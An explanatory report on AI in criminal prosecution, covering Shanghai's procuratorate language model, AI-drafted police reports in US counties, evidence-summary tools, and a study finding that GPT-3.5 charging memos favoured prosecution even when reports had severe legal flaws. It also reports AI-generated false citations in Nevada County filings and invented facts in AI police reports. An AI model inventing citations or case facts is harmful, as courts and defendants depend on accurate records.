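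Prosecutors have to enter details from each case into a structured record when the case arrives, while they handle it and after the judgment. Shanghai's automatic filling software extracts these details from the case documents and enters them with one click. Here the software only prepares documents, which is the lowest degree of delegation. A mistake could still mislead supervisors, who use data from the same records to check prosecutors' work.

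### The language model that Shanghai has ordered

Shanghai's procuratorate sets out much more ambitious plans for the system in *检察法律监督通用认知基础语言模型子系统（2026年升级改造）建设项目采购需求*, a purchase specification for upgrading its language model. The supplier must finish by 31 July 2027. What the office has ordered may differ from what prosecutors eventually receive or use.

The existing model covers dangerous driving, intentional injury and theft. The upgrade adds nine categories of offence, including fraud, drug crime and picking quarrels, and involves processing more than 20 million pages of old case files. The software must first sort the documents in a police file by type, distinguishing at least 200 types, and extract the people, times, places and actions. It then links each alleged fact to the supporting evidence, flags contradictions and drafts a list of problems with suggested solutions. A similar-case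 search will compare the file with earlier judgments for the same offence. The prosecutor therefore has to know the charge before searching, and the results can't show that prosecutors usually charge such conduct as a different offence.

From all this, the software will draft the review report, the internal document in which a prosecutor examines a case before deciding what to do with it. The report has five parts: the basic details, the police's opinion, the review of the evidence, the facts found, and the reviewing opinion. The specification requires the software to generate text for all five, including the reviewing opinion, which recommends what should happen to the suspect.

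The software will take the police's opinion from the document in which they recommend prosecution. It must change the point of view, replacing expressions such as "our bureau" with wording suitable for a procuratorate's report. The report should still label this part as the police's view. But a prosecutor may now receive the officer's account in the procuratorate's own style, which raises the earlier problem of who writes the description of a case.

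Prosecutors can check the draft against the evidence, because each summary links to the exact place in the file that supports it. They can also edit the text, add or delete evidence, and tell the software to analyse the material again. When they are satisfied, they confirm the passage, which locks it until they withdraw the confirmation. But if a prosecutor changes the software's wording, the link to the source stops working. Anyone who reviews the report later can therefore trace the software's unaltered sentences to the evidence more easily than the prosecutor's corrections.

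The system also helps prosecutors question suspects. It drafts questions in advance based on weaknesses in the police's evidence, transcribes the interview live, and alerts the prosecutor to contradictions in the suspect's account, with a suggested follow-up. For example, the woman with the headphones might first say that she had been on the phone since she entered the shop, and later that the call came at the till. An alert could help expose a lie, but it could also make the interview focus on an ordinary slip of memory.

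Some of the planned functions could protect suspects. About 20 models will check whether the police followed the rules, for example whether they took a detained person to a detention centre within 24 hours, and whether interrogation records are so similar that an officer probably copied and pasted them. Software can detect copied text across several interviews more easily than a prosecutor who reads one file at a time.

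The project has modest targets. The system should support at least 500 cases a month and answer questions with at least 90 per cent accuracy. The document does not define accuracy for a reviewing opinion. If one in ten opinions on whether to prosecute were wrong, the prosecutors confirming the drafts would have to catch 50 errors a month at a caseload of 500.

### Who is supposed to decide

Officially, the prosecutor decides. Chinese policy presents AI as an aid, not a replacement, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, and Shanghai's specification describes "human-machine collaboration" that relieves prosecutors of repetitive work. The confirmation button is consistent with this position, but it records only that someone accepted the text, not how long the prosecutor spent on the file.

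In their Procuratorate Daily article, the academics 费 and 吴 go further. They propose rules under which only the prosecutor decides a case, and an AI's conclusion has no legal effect until the prosecutor has independently reviewed its substance. Procuratorates would also have to tell people when an algorithm may substantially affect their rights, and let them object and have a human look again. Wu and Lin's finding that defence lawyers often do not know about System 206 suggests that practice in Shanghai is some way from these proposals.

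### Checks on every case

Software also lets superiors monitor how prosecutors decide cases. In October 2024 the Supreme People's Procuratorate abolished its performance indicators and stopped ranking regions by their case data, to reduce pointless bureaucracy. It has instead emphasised the quality of individual cases, under the slogan "every case must be checked". A second Shanghai specification, *检察管理子系统建设项目采购需求*, describes the software for checking them. The project has a target of at least 5,000 users, compared with 500 for the language model.

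The prosecutor who handled the case checks it first, reviewing its substance along with the procedural mistakes and data errors collected by the software. A colleague from the same department then examines the case, and the head of department and the office's leaders may have to approve the result. Some cases are evaluated further and graded excellent, qualified, flawed or unqualified.

Two of the automatic checks bear directly on the prosecutor's independence. One compares the indictment or the non-prosecution decision with the police's recommendation. It displays differences in the facts, the legal classification and the factors that affect the sentence, and the prosecutor must enter a response to them. Prosecutors therefore have to explain themselves only when they depart from the police's version, for example by concluding that the woman with the headphones did not intend to steal them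 and so committed no theft.

The other check identifies cases in which the prosecutor did not use the sentencing model. The specification doesn't describe this as a fault, and it mentions no warning for a sentence that departs from the model's figure. Even so, the model is less optional if the system lists the cases in which prosecutors didn't use it. Wu and Lin's findings suggest having prosecutors form an opinion before looking at the prediction as a safeguard, but the check can't show whether they did.

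Managers will have a profile of each prosecutor, drawn as a radar chart with eight measures: number of cases, efficiency, quality, effect, professional ability, research, honours and corruption risk. Heads of department can see the main data for their own staff, and administrators in each office can see individual profiles. City-level administrators get anonymous group data. Quality-check results count towards performance assessments, awards and promotion, and officials can be held responsible for cases with serious problems.

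According to Ying, 424 procuratorate staff faced punishment in 2025 for misconduct involving their official powers. Without supervision, a decision to drop a case in return for a bribe might go unnoticed, and comparing every declination with the police file is a reasonable way to look for such decisions. In Shanghai, the prosecutor can object to a check's findings, and a superior then considers the objection.

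The checks make it more troublesome for a prosecutor to depart from the police and the sentencing model than to follow them. China's responsibility system makes the prosecutor who handles a case answer for it, whatever the software suggested. If the prosecutor follows both and the result is wrong, others can share the blame. A prosecutor who departs from both has to defend the decision alone, and the software displays where it differs from the police's and records that the model was not used.

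## Case intake and evidence software in Western prosecutors' offices

Shanghai has ordered a single system that would take a case from the police file to a draft opinion on whether to prosecute. Prosecutors' offices in the United States and Europe have mostly bought or tested separate tools for the earlier stages, such as transcribing video and searching messages. Companies also sell software that drafts charges, but the heads of these offices tend to insist that their own tools leave charging decisions to people. The tools can still influence those decisions by affecting what is in the file, which parts a prosecutor reads, and when.

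Suppose the headphones case happened in an American county where the police and the prosecutors use software at every stage.

### The police report

The guard tells a police officer what happened while the officer's body camera records the conversation. The officer then opens Draft One, a report-writing tool from Axon, the maker of Tasers. It produces a narrative from the audio, which the officer edits and approves. Anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned aloud, such as how slight the guard's graze was, will be missing unless the officer adds it. So will anything the software can't make out. If traffic drowns out the woman's explanation that she was on the phone, the draft may describe a theft and a push but nothing that suggests a defence.

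The King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office, which covers Seattle, told the police in September 2024 that it would not accept any narrative produced with the help of AI. Chief deputy Daniel Clark announced the decision in a memo that GeekWire published in full. The office had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. A busy officer could easily miss a mistake like that and later insist in court that the report was accurate. Axon's Draft One kept no copy of its original draft, so the officer could not prove that the software had made the mistake. Clark also objected that the product did not track its error rate. Axon replied that it had calibrated the model to minimise speculation, and that an officer must edit, review and approve every report.

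The refusal probably still stands. In 2025 a spokesman repeated that the office needed humans to write every report, according to Fox 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*. Bartholomew (2026), in *Clackamas County District Attorney's office looks to spend on new AI tools*, described the office as leading the pushback against AI in police reports and mentioned no change of policy. But the rule is hard to enforce if officers don't admit to using AI. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) reported that a Seattle sergeant acknowledged using AI tools only after a complaint about the sergeant's internal reports.

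Other prosecutors accept these reports if the officer discloses the use of AI. Sim Gill, the district attorney of Salt Lake County, Utah, told KSL (2026) that officers should disclose it and check the contents themselves, since he will call the officer to testify, not the software. Fox 7 Austin's *Hays County votes against law enforcement technology contract* reported that in Hays County, Texas, the report-writing tool was dropped from the sheriff's planned purchase of Axon software after the district attorney's office raised concerns. The county later cancelled the rest of the purchase.

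### The Maricopa County rulings

Two rulings in Maricopa County, Arizona, in November 2026 showed that disclosure can cause its own problems. In one case, a state trooper arrested a driver on 29 October after allegedly seeing his car travel at over 100 miles per hour in a 65 zone. The man was accused of driving under the influence, speeding and having an open container of alcohol in the car, according to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*. The trooper had prepared the arrest statement with Truleo, another AI tool. A note at the end disclosed this and said that all the facts were "based solely on the officer's account". Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the county's Superior Court, could not determine probable cause and released the driver.

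Fenzel couldn't tell how much of the narrative the software had written, because the papers did not include the trooper's original account. He did not find anything false in the statement. When a trooper writes that a driver's eyes were bloodshot and watery, the sentence is evidence that the trooper saw them. But software might write the same sentence either because the trooper said so or because the phrase appears in so many drink-driving reports.

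State police rules should make such an addition less likely. A spokesman told Pereira and Watts, in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*, that the trooper must check the draft against body-camera footage and other evidence, and that a supervisor must review it. But the statement before Fenzel didn't show what the trooper had changed. Fenzel's order left prosecutors free to continue. They charged the driver, who then missed his arraignment on 12 November, according to Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI to write police report*.

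The other case began on the day of that arraignment, when police in Gilbert arrested a woman after a family dispute and used Draft One for the report. Fenzel again found no probable cause for the most serious allegation, felony aggravated assault, but for a reason unrelated to AI. ABC15 reported that the narrative did not show that the alleged victim had reasonably feared imminent injury. According to the narrative, the woman had made no specific threats and had not moved towards the alleged victim. Fenzel did find probable cause for two misdemeanours, disorderly conduct and criminal damage, though he gave the evidence limited weight because he knew little about the AI's contribution.

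Gilbert police later told ABC15 that one of the victims said the woman had held a knife in front of their face. It is unclear whether the narrative included this detail or whether it would have changed Fenzel's mind. The felony allegation still failed at this stage because of information missing from a report, and the county attorney passed the charges to the town's prosecutor for review.

Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the county attorney's office had already sent police agencies a disclosure template for officers to adapt, while admitting that it did not know exactly what judges wanted. In the template, the officer declares that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and organisation, and that the officer provided all the facts. This answers part of Fenzel's question, but it does not give the court the officer's original account. An officer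 who used Draft One might also struggle to sign the declaration truthfully, because Draft One composes the narrative from a recording.

One commissioner made these decisions about whether there was probable cause to hold two people, and Gilbert police knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised the same concern. The decisions don't bar charges based on an AI-drafted report. A prosecutor might reasonably ask for the original recording and the unedited draft before relying on such a report, though in King County's experience the draft may no longer exist.

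### Transcripts, searches and summaries

Once the police have uploaded the report and recordings, the prosecutor may have far more material than anyone has time to review. Gill gave KSL the example of five officers, each with a camera, who spend 45 minutes at an incident and produce nearly four hours of video. His office uses AI to make searchable transcripts and direct attorneys to moments that may matter, which Gill then watches himself.

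That habit protects him against a wrong transcript, but not against a relevant moment the software never flagged. If a prosecutor searches the recordings in the headphones case for "phone call", the results will not include the woman telling an officer, "I was talking to my mum."

The same limitation applied when prosecutors in Montgomery County, Texas, searched a convicted man's Snapchat records. They used an AI tool to find his conversations with people who identified as children, and checked the results against the original records before giving them to the judge for sentencing. This kind of check exposes messages that the tool selected wrongly, but finding messages that it wrongly left out requires reading at least a sample of the rest. Omissions matter more before a charge than at sentencing, because the missing messages might show that the suspect is innocent.

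Summaries are harder to check than search results. Clackamas County, Oregon, planned to give its prosecutors summaries and search results through Axon's Justice Premier Plus, a package that transcribes recordings, picks out key events and includes a summarising tool called Brief One. In *Approval of a Contract with Axon Enterprise*, District Attorney Wentworth (2026) asked the county's commissioners to approve $1,946,228.06 over ten years. Wentworth mentioned better evidence analysis and help with discovery (giving evidence to the defence), trial preparation and exhibits, but not charging. The commissioners were due to vote on the contract on 9 April 2026, as part of a list of items they did not plan to discuss.

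A two-line summary of the headphones case might read, "Suspect left without paying and pushed a guard. Suspect says she forgot." This is accurate but omits the phone call that makes her explanation believable, and a prosecutor with forty files that morning may see no reason to open the recording. Under the contract, Axon supplies all its software "as is", without a warranty that it is fit for a particular purpose, though the county can leave on 30 days' notice. The district attorney's office did not answer Bartholomew's questions about the new software, so it is not publicly known whether its prosecutors could charge someone based on a summary alone.

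Clark, whose King County office was still considering the same package, told Bartholomew that he was more comfortable with software that finds every mention of "gun" in jail calls, because a person can listen to the call and discover that somebody said "gum". He was more worried about software that suggests whom to charge and with what, and he wanted clear rules for how prosecutors may use summaries.

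Giving the defence the same tools could help catch what a prosecutor's search misses. An eight-year Axon contract in Travis County, Texas, provides automatic transcription and translation to public defenders as well as prosecutors, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Travis County Commissioners approve new law enforcement tech contract*. A defender looking for innocent explanations will search for different words, though in most cases that search would happen after the charge.

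### Missing evidence and the queue

Software could also warn prosecutors that a file is incomplete. In a post carried by the law-blog directory Practice Source, Judge Schlegel imagines a system that works overnight to sort new cases, assess the strength of the evidence, draft charges, and flag missing items, such as surveillance footage that a report mentions but the police have not supplied. He calls this increasingly realistic but does not describe it as already in use. Montgomery County has a much narrower tool that compares draft warrant affidavits with the original reports and can catch errors such as transposed digits in a serial number.

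A warning that evidence is missing can also delay a case, since a file waiting for evidence may drop out of the review queue. Something similar happened in Seattle without AI. According to The Stranger's *Seattle City Attorney's Office Has 3,800 More Backlogged Cases Than Originally Reported* (2026), the new city attorney, Erika Evans, first put her office's backlog at about 1,300 cases, then discovered it was 5,100. She mainly blamed case software from 1999. Her predecessor's office had also left about 1,000 cases without a crime category and had not counted drink-driving cases waiting for laboratory results. The time limit for prosecution had already passed in a few cases. Evans planned to take the most serious old cases first, but not ahead of new ones.

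The order of review matters most when prosecutors can't review every file. Suppose an office receives 200 files a week and its prosecutors can review 180. If they take the files in order of arrival, everybody waits longer. If they take the most serious first, the 20 least serious are left over each week, which adds up to 1,040 in a year. A shop theft in which someone grazed a hand could easily stay among them until it is too late to charge anyone. The software's low ranking would then have had the same effect as a declination, although the software never recommended one and no prosecutor decided on one.

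Many people would welcome that outcome in the headphones case but might not in others. Phoenix New Times' *Who Botched the DUI Case Against This Phoenix Cop?* (2022) described a drink-driving case against a police officer in Maricopa County that lapsed after a year without a charge. The sheriff's office and the county attorney's office both denied responsibility.

A deliberate decision to decline a case is better documented. Under the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office's *Filing and Disposition Standards* (2026), a senior deputy must approve every decision to charge or decline, the office records its reasons for declining, and police or victims can appeal. The standards also publicly set priorities. Prosecutors should charge a crime against a person if the evidence is sufficient to go to a jury, but other crimes only if a conviction is probable. An office that used software to rank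 its cases could likewise publish the ranking rules, and require a prosecutor to sign off on any case that is about to expire.

Shortages of lawyers make a low rank more dangerous. The prosecuting attorney in Yakima County, Washington, told WTOP News (*Prosecutors are declining to charge more felony domestic violence cases*, 2026) that his office was declining more property crimes because there were not enough prosecutors or public defenders. In Spokane County, declined felony domestic violence cases rose from one or two a month to 25 in March 2026. Police and victims' advocates blamed new limits on public defenders' caseloads, but the county's prosecutor disagreed and said his office based these decisions on the strength of the evidence.

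### What offices rule out

Prosecutors' promises about AI mostly concern the final decision. Gill says his office will not delegate charging decisions to AI or use it to write substantive motions. Mike Holley, the district attorney of Montgomery County, rejects the idea of AI deciding on its own whether to dismiss a case, offer a plea deal or divert a suspect. He says he might want very different outcomes for a teenager who steals a tie for a job interview and someone who steals for the thrill, even though the offence may be the same. A prosecutor can make that distinction only if he or she learns about the job interview, which a summary could easily leave out.

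A spokesperson for Tennessee's state conference of prosecutors made a broader claim, that "AI does not handle any cases in any capacity", according to Hoodline's *Tennessee DAs Turn to AI to Tame Growing Caseloads* (2026). But the conference's director, Stephen Crump, had told lawmakers that district attorneys' offices use AI for legal research, trial preparation and the kind of work an executive assistant does. Trial preparation is surely work on a case, so the spokesperson presumably meant that AI makes no decisions. Overworked prosecutors are the most likely to rely on a summary, and Crump said that the state was short of about 75 prosecutors. He also warned that an overworked prosecutor is dangerous to innocent people.

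European prosecution services use such software less. The Consultative Council of European Prosecutors' *Thematic study of the CCPE on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) is based on answers from 31 countries, most of which made no general use of AI in prosecution or were at an early stage. The United Kingdom was not among them, so the study does not cover the Crown Prosecution Service. Austria uses AI more than most, to transcribe and translate evidence, analyse large data sets during investigations and organise the facts in very large cases.

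German prosecutors reported no use of AI. Their constitution requires humans to make prosecutorial decisions. When the police use AI in an investigation, the case file must record it. Finland's prosecution service forbids the use of AI to draft official decisions. Slovenian law allows automated processing to contribute to a decision that affects someone's rights, as long as a prosecutor makes the final decision.

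France and Latvia have come closest to using software for triage. French prosecutors are testing software that predicts outcomes in common, similar cases such as traffic offences, and a prosecutor must verify each prediction. Latvia's prosecutor general is developing a tool to make decisions about petty crime, including minor theft, more consistent. In the table, "no" means that no buyer, maker or prosecutor has described the tool as sorting cases.

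| Tool | What it does | Sorts cases by priority, strength or treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft One and Truleo | Draft police reports | No |
| Salt Lake County's evidence tools | Transcribe video and point to relevant moments | No |
| Justice Premier Plus | Transcribes, picks out key events and summarises | No |
| French experiment | Predicts outcomes in common traffic cases | Partly, by likely outcome |
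| Latvian tool, in development | Supports consistent decisions on petty crime | Possibly, by suitable treatment |

### Time saved and errors made

Most evidence that these tools save time comes from people who use or sell them. Holley estimated that the Snapchat search would have taken his staff hours or perhaps days by hand. TimePilot builds timelines and summaries from police files. A sheriff's official in Douglas County, Colorado, told commissioners that it reduced months of work to an hour or two, according to Colorado Politics' *Douglas County approves AI system for sheriff's investigations* (2026). His office had tried it on 30 major cases and was asking for money to buy it. French prosecutors told the Consultative Council that their experiments had saved considerable time but gave no figure.

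Axon promotes its products with its own research. Its *2025 AI in Justice Trends Report* (2025) surveyed nearly 400 prosecutors, public defenders and investigators, and three in four believed that AI made their work faster and easier. The survey measured opinion, and it didn't distinguish between time saved by skipping useless footage and time saved by not watching something important. Axon also advertises a double-blind study in which outside experts, including prosecutors, compared Draft One's reports with traditional ones.

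None of the offices described here appears to have published an independent measurement of the time its evidence tools save or the errors they make. The experiment by Pulvino and colleagues was independent, but it tested memos that recommend whether to prosecute, not transcripts or searches. The Policing Project's *AI & Prosecution* (2025), which drew on interviews with prosecutors across the United States, recommends that offices validate and monitor their technology.

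An office could use closed cases to test how often its software omits important facts. Experienced prosecutors would read each file in full, list the facts that mattered to the charge, and count how many were missing from the software's summary or search results. French prosecutors already use closed files to test whether AI can draft requests for searches and wiretaps.

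## Language models that draft charging memos and recommend charges

After reviewing the evidence, prosecutors often have to explain in writing what they want to do with a case, and companies now sell software that writes the first draft. Pulvino and colleagues quote some of the advertising. ProsecutionAI, a startup, says its product drafts potential charges and prosecution memos, cuts a day's work to an hour, and helps prosecutors make "fairer charging decisions". Callidus offers to prepare motions, witness lists and sentencing memoranda, and calls its product "a Turbocharged ChatGPT for Criminal Law". Thomson Reuters markets its CoCounsel assistant to criminal lawyers for writing better briefs or analysing whether a police search was constitutional. The advertisements don't show how many offices have bought these products, or how often prosecutors accept the charges the software proposes.

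### From a police report to a memo

These tools rely on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word. The user gives the model a prompt containing instructions and the police report, which is sometimes itself an AI draft. In the headphones case, the user might identify themselves as a prosecutor, name the theft statute, and ask for a memo to a supervisor that lists the possible charges and recommends what to do. Some tools also search a legal database and add the results to the prompt. The model then writes the whole memo, from the facts to the recommendation.

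A memo about theft needs a sentence on intention. If the police report leaves out the woman's phone call, the model can draw only on the guard's account and patterns from other theft cases. It may write that she "intended to keep the headphones" only because such sentences are common in theft memos, and the prosecutor may read this as a conclusion from the evidence.

### An experiment with 20 police reports

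Pulvino and colleagues tested whether AI-written memos treat Black and white suspects differently. They collected police reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City through public records requests, and randomly chose 20 that described arrests for shoplifting or drug offences. They made 30 copies of each report, half with names common among Black men and half with names common among white men. Each copy also stated the suspect's race and sex.

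They also wrote a second version of each report with a planted legal flaw. Eight flaws were minor, such as a small inconsistency. Four were moderate and made the evidence less reliable without ruling out a prosecution. The other eight were severe, such as an unconstitutional search or a fact showing that the suspect had not committed the offence.

The researchers then wrote four prompts, a short and a detailed one each for a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. In the short prosecutor prompt, they asked for a memo recommending charges or dismissal. In the detailed one, they added diversion as an option and told the model to consider caseloads and limited resources. They also asked it to discuss facts missing from the report but typical of such cases, which comes close to asking it to guess. In every prompt, they requested a score as well as a memo. Because a language model can answer the same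 question differently each time, they submitted every combination of report and prompt 30 times, producing more than 140,000 memos.

The table shows approximate average scores, calculated from the study's published regression results. The scale runs to 100, and a score above 50 favours prosecution.

| Prompt | No planted flaw | Minor flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, for a defence lawyer | 74 | 70 | 68 | 39 |
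| Detailed, for a prosecutor | 80 | 76 | 74 | 49 |
| Short, for a defence lawyer | 85 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Short, for a prosecutor | 88 | 85 | 85 | 60 |

With the detailed defence prompt, minor and moderate flaws lowered the score by about 4 to 6 points, and a severe flaw lowered it by about 35. With the short prompts, which usually produced memos of a few sentences, the average score favoured prosecution even when the flaw was severe. The scoring may explain part of the gap between short and detailed prompts, since the short prompts asked for a number out of 10 and did not define the midpoint.

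Race had no clear effect on the scores. White suspects scored less than half a point higher than Black suspects, and the smallest difference the test could have detected was roughly one to two and a half points. Pulvino and colleagues point out that a tool that favours prosecution for everyone would still have the greatest effect on the groups that police arrest most.

Some of the memos missed problems that a new prosecutor should spot. In one version with a planted legal flaw, the police had stopped a man only because he was handing out flyers on a public pavement, then searched him and found one or two grams of crack cocaine. A court would probably exclude the drugs, but the model recommended prosecution and cited the seriousness of the offence. Another memo predicted a prosecution for drug possession even though it noted that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine. The model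 correctly recommended dismissal when the report stated outright that the police had the wrong people.

The high scores under the defence prompts are less surprising given that those prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, not what the prosecutor should do. A defence lawyer's assistant who expects a charge may be right, and isn't necessarily biased against the client.

The appropriate level for the scores is also unclear. The study compares them with the policies of offices that decline or divert minor cases, not with prosecutors' decisions in these 20 cases. Some offices prosecute every shoplifting case they can prove and others divert most of them, so an average score of 80 could be far too high in one county and about right in another.

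The planted flaws provide better evidence because each flawed report can be compared with its own original. A slightly lower score for a moderate flaw may be reasonable, since the prosecution could still go ahead. But severely flawed cases still averaged 49 under the detailed prosecutor prompt, which means the model was close to undecided about cases that a prosecutor should probably have dropped.

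The researchers also found that 36 per cent of memos that mentioned a legal problem still recommended prosecution. They identified these memos by searching for words including "footage" and "weak". A memo saying that camera footage proved the theft would therefore count as mentioning a problem, so the true figure could be lower.

Pulvino and colleagues suspect that the model learned its preference from its training text. Police reports, charging documents and press releases describe cases from the prosecution's side, while cases that prosecutors drop leave little public writing. This resembles the selective-labels problem in charge prediction. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

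### What newer models do

The experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced with much more capable models. The scores were not real charging decisions, and the results don't describe the models that prosecutors could use today. Pulvino and colleagues argue that newer models will have hidden preferences of their own, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment, but nobody appears to have done so in published work with models from 2025 or 2026.

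The nearest substitute is Lu and colleagues' test of newer models on Chinese prosecutors' decisions. The models had trouble with discretionary declinations and with recognising when the law excluded liability, but most did better on cases with weak evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 score of 0.83 on cases that prosecutors had dropped for insufficient evidence and 0.56 on legal exclusions. GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and 0.30, respectively.

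On the smaller balanced sample, a medium amount of reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on legal exclusions from 0.54 to 0.78 but lowered its score on discretionary declinations from 0.45 to 0.38. This fits the difference between the tasks, since a model can work through a legal definition step by step but has no such definition to apply when deciding whether a guilty person deserves a second chance.

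The balanced sample also gives a rough idea of whether newer models still lean towards prosecution. Prosecutors had declined 75 of its cases and prosecuted the other 25. The published scores imply that GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning would have prosecuted about 22 of the declined cases and dropped about 3 of the prosecuted ones, while Gemini would have prosecuted about 10 and dropped about 2. Both models therefore made proportionally more mistakes in favour of prosecution, though the difference was small for Gemini. Neither wrote memos for an American prosecutor, so a drafting tool that uses the same models might behave differently.

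### Attempted murder or aggravated assault

Choosing among charges can be hard even when prosecution is clearly justified. The New Atlantis' *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution* (2026), an essay co-written by a former prosecutor, describes a June 2021 case from Albuquerque, New Mexico, in which a sheriff's deputy came across a car driving erratically on an interstate. Somebody in the car fired a gun, and the driver fled. Nobody was hurt, and the police later identified and arrested the driver. The deputy's dashboard camera recorded the sound of the shots but not the suspect.

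The prosecutor could have charged attempted murder. In New Mexico, attempted first-degree murder requires a deliberate intention to kill and a substantial step towards doing so. A court can't presume that intention merely because someone fired a gun. None of the shots hit the deputy's car, although early news reports said several had. The defence could argue that they were warning shots, or that a person who wanted to kill the deputy from close range would not have missed.

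The prosecutor instead charged aggravated assault on a peace officer, which did not require proof of intent to kill. According to The New Atlantis, the sentence would be comparable, so the more serious charge offered little benefit and risked an acquittal. (Prosecutors can often reduce that risk by charging both offences, an option the essay does not discuss.) The lesser charge could still fail if the sounds were fireworks or a car backfiring, a possibility the essay also mentions, because nobody would then have committed either offence.

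An essay in The New Atlantis predicts that Claude and ChatGPT may disagree when given the same news story and asked for a charging memo, with one recommending attempted murder and the other aggravated assault. It also predicts that both will invent facts, such as body-camera footage. This example is only an illustration, because the essay does not name the model versions or report how often they disagreed.

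The models might disagree for several reasons. The news story falsely reported that bullets had hit the car, which would make an intent to kill more likely. One model might weigh that claim heavily, while another might focus on the rule that firing a gun is not enough to prove that intent. A general request for a charging memo also leaves open whether to choose the most serious available charge or the one most likely to succeed at trial. Even the same model might give different answers on different attempts.

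An office could fix some of these problems by giving the model the corrected police file and the office's charging standard, and telling it to list the evidence for each element of each offence. Two prosecutors who followed the same steps might still disagree about the Albuquerque case, so a disagreement between chatbots does not prove that either has made a mistake.

### Whether accuracy would be enough

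The New Atlantis argues that more accurate models would not solve the main problem, which is that a language model produces plausible text with no audit trail and nobody to answer for it. Better models, on this view, only make it easier to mistake good writing for sound judgment. The prosecutor in Albuquerque, by contrast, signed her name to the charge and had to defend it against motions, prove it to a jury and explain it on any appeal. If she was wrong, others could examine her reasoning and correct it.

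Human prosecutors' reasons for a charge often go unrecorded too. The New Atlantis acknowledges that none of the prosecutor's reasoning appeared in the complaint or the indictment. Pulvino and colleagues cite legal scholars who call prosecutors' decision-making a "black box" because the law rarely requires prosecutors to disclose their reasons. A supervisor can ask a prosecutor to explain a charge, but months later the prosecutor may sincerely give tidier reasons than the ones that led to the decision.

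Software can also keep better records than the essay suggests. An office could save the police file, the prompt, the model version and every draft. The system that Shanghai's procuratorate has ordered would link each summary to the evidence that supports it. Such a log would record the model's input and output, but not why the model produced that output. The reasons in a memo may just be text that usually accompanies such a recommendation, and may have had little to do with how the model arrived at it.

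An office can, however, test a model by giving it the same case many times, which wouldn't work with a prosecutor, who would remember the earlier attempts. In the Albuquerque case, it could submit the file 30 times with bullet holes in the deputy's car and 30 times without, and see how often the recommended charge changed. Pulvino and colleagues used this method to find a pattern that a reader of one memo would probably have missed.

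Under the essay's proposal, AI tools would follow rules that the office has approved, give the same answer to the same facts, leave a record that others can check, and change only when the institution revises its rules. These requirements are sensible, but consistency alone doesn't make recommendations good, since a model could recommend prosecution every time a search was illegal. The proposal would work best where an office can write down its policy, such as a value below which it diverts first-time shoplifters, and less well for judging whether a jury will believe that someone fired a warning shot.

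Responsibility is harder to replace than record-keeping. A log can't take a prosecutor's place before a judge, and an office can't discipline a model for bringing a malicious charge. So the claim that no gain in accuracy would be enough is persuasive for software that issues charges on its own, but much less so for software that drafts a memo which a prosecutor then checks against the evidence and adopts for reasons he or she can defend. Accuracy matters a great deal in that arrangement because the prosecutor has to catch every mistake the model makes.

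The New Atlantis also raises a concern about how prosecutors learn to catch such mistakes. Junior lawyers develop judgment by drafting documents and having senior colleagues correct them. If software writes the drafts, they get less of this practice, and an office may eventually have fewer people who can tell a sound memo from one that is only plausible.

### Invented citations in Nevada County

In autumn 2025, prosecutors in Nevada County, a small county in California, filed court documents containing false statements in four felony cases after using generative AI to write or proofread them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*. Poor supervision of a junior prosecutor is one of the issues in the dispute. No report suggests that AI chose whom the office charged or with what offence.

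The best-known filing concerned Kyle Kjoller, who had asked an appeals court to rule that his pretrial detention was unlawful. The prosecutor, Madison Maxwell, filed a response that cited eight cases. According to Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message* (2026), three of them did not exist and three others did not support the brief's claims. The response also relied on an irrelevant part of the state constitution.

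Maxwell first blamed haste. The Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief* quotes an email in which one of Kjoller's lawyers wrote that Maxwell had said the cases were all real and she had confused them because she had several open in different tabs. The office later called the mistakes "scrivener's errors", or slips in copying or writing. In a statement that YubaNet published, the office acknowledged that a prosecutor had used AI in one filing, and said it had withdrawn that filing and reminded its lawyers to verify every citation.

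The appeals court twice refused to impose sanctions but ordered a new bail hearing, according to the ABA Journal. Kjoller's case ended in convictions for several firearms offences. In January 2026 the California Supreme Court told the appeals court to make the district attorney's office explain why it should not face sanctions. The office admitted the following month that the false citations had "all the markings" of AI hallucinations, according to *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* by Civil Rights Corps, a non-profit that represents Kjoller. The office said an audit covering 18 months had found no pattern of such errors outside the four cases.

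Maxwell, who handled three of the four, has since given a different account in a sworn declaration. She said that her supervisor, Lydia Stuart, had urged prosecutors to use AI although the office had no policy or training for it. Maxwell had joined in July 2024, straight from law school, and said she did not know that a language model could invent cases. She said Stuart had refused to let her immediately report the mistakes and apologise to the court, the defence lawyers and the suspects. The declaration is part of her argument against being sanctioned, so she has an interest in blaming the office. The office did not immediately respond to the reporter's questions about her accusations.

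Maxwell added that she still can't say which errors came from AI, which from her own drafting, and which from symptoms of her then-uncontrolled diabetes. Saved prompts and drafts might have shown the source of each error.

Days after Maxwell's declaration came to light, the appeals court appointed a judge as referee to look into the matter. District Attorney Jesse Wilson has since said his office has taken corrective measures and looks forward to working with the referee, according to CBS News' *Nevada County DA faces scrutiny after prosecutors allegedly used generative AI*. There appears to be no decision on sanctions yet.

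Few known cases of AI-generated falsehoods in court filings involve prosecutors. The researcher Damien Charlotin has counted more than 130 such filings in California, most of them apparently by lawyers other than prosecutors or by people representing themselves. The ABA Journal reported that a database of such filings listed only one by prosecutors, and that it came from Israel. Prosecutors may be more careful than other lawyers, or their mistakes may be less likely to come to light, as California's association of public defenders argues. In Nevada County, the public defender's office has less than half the district attorney's budget, and it had help from outside lawyers.

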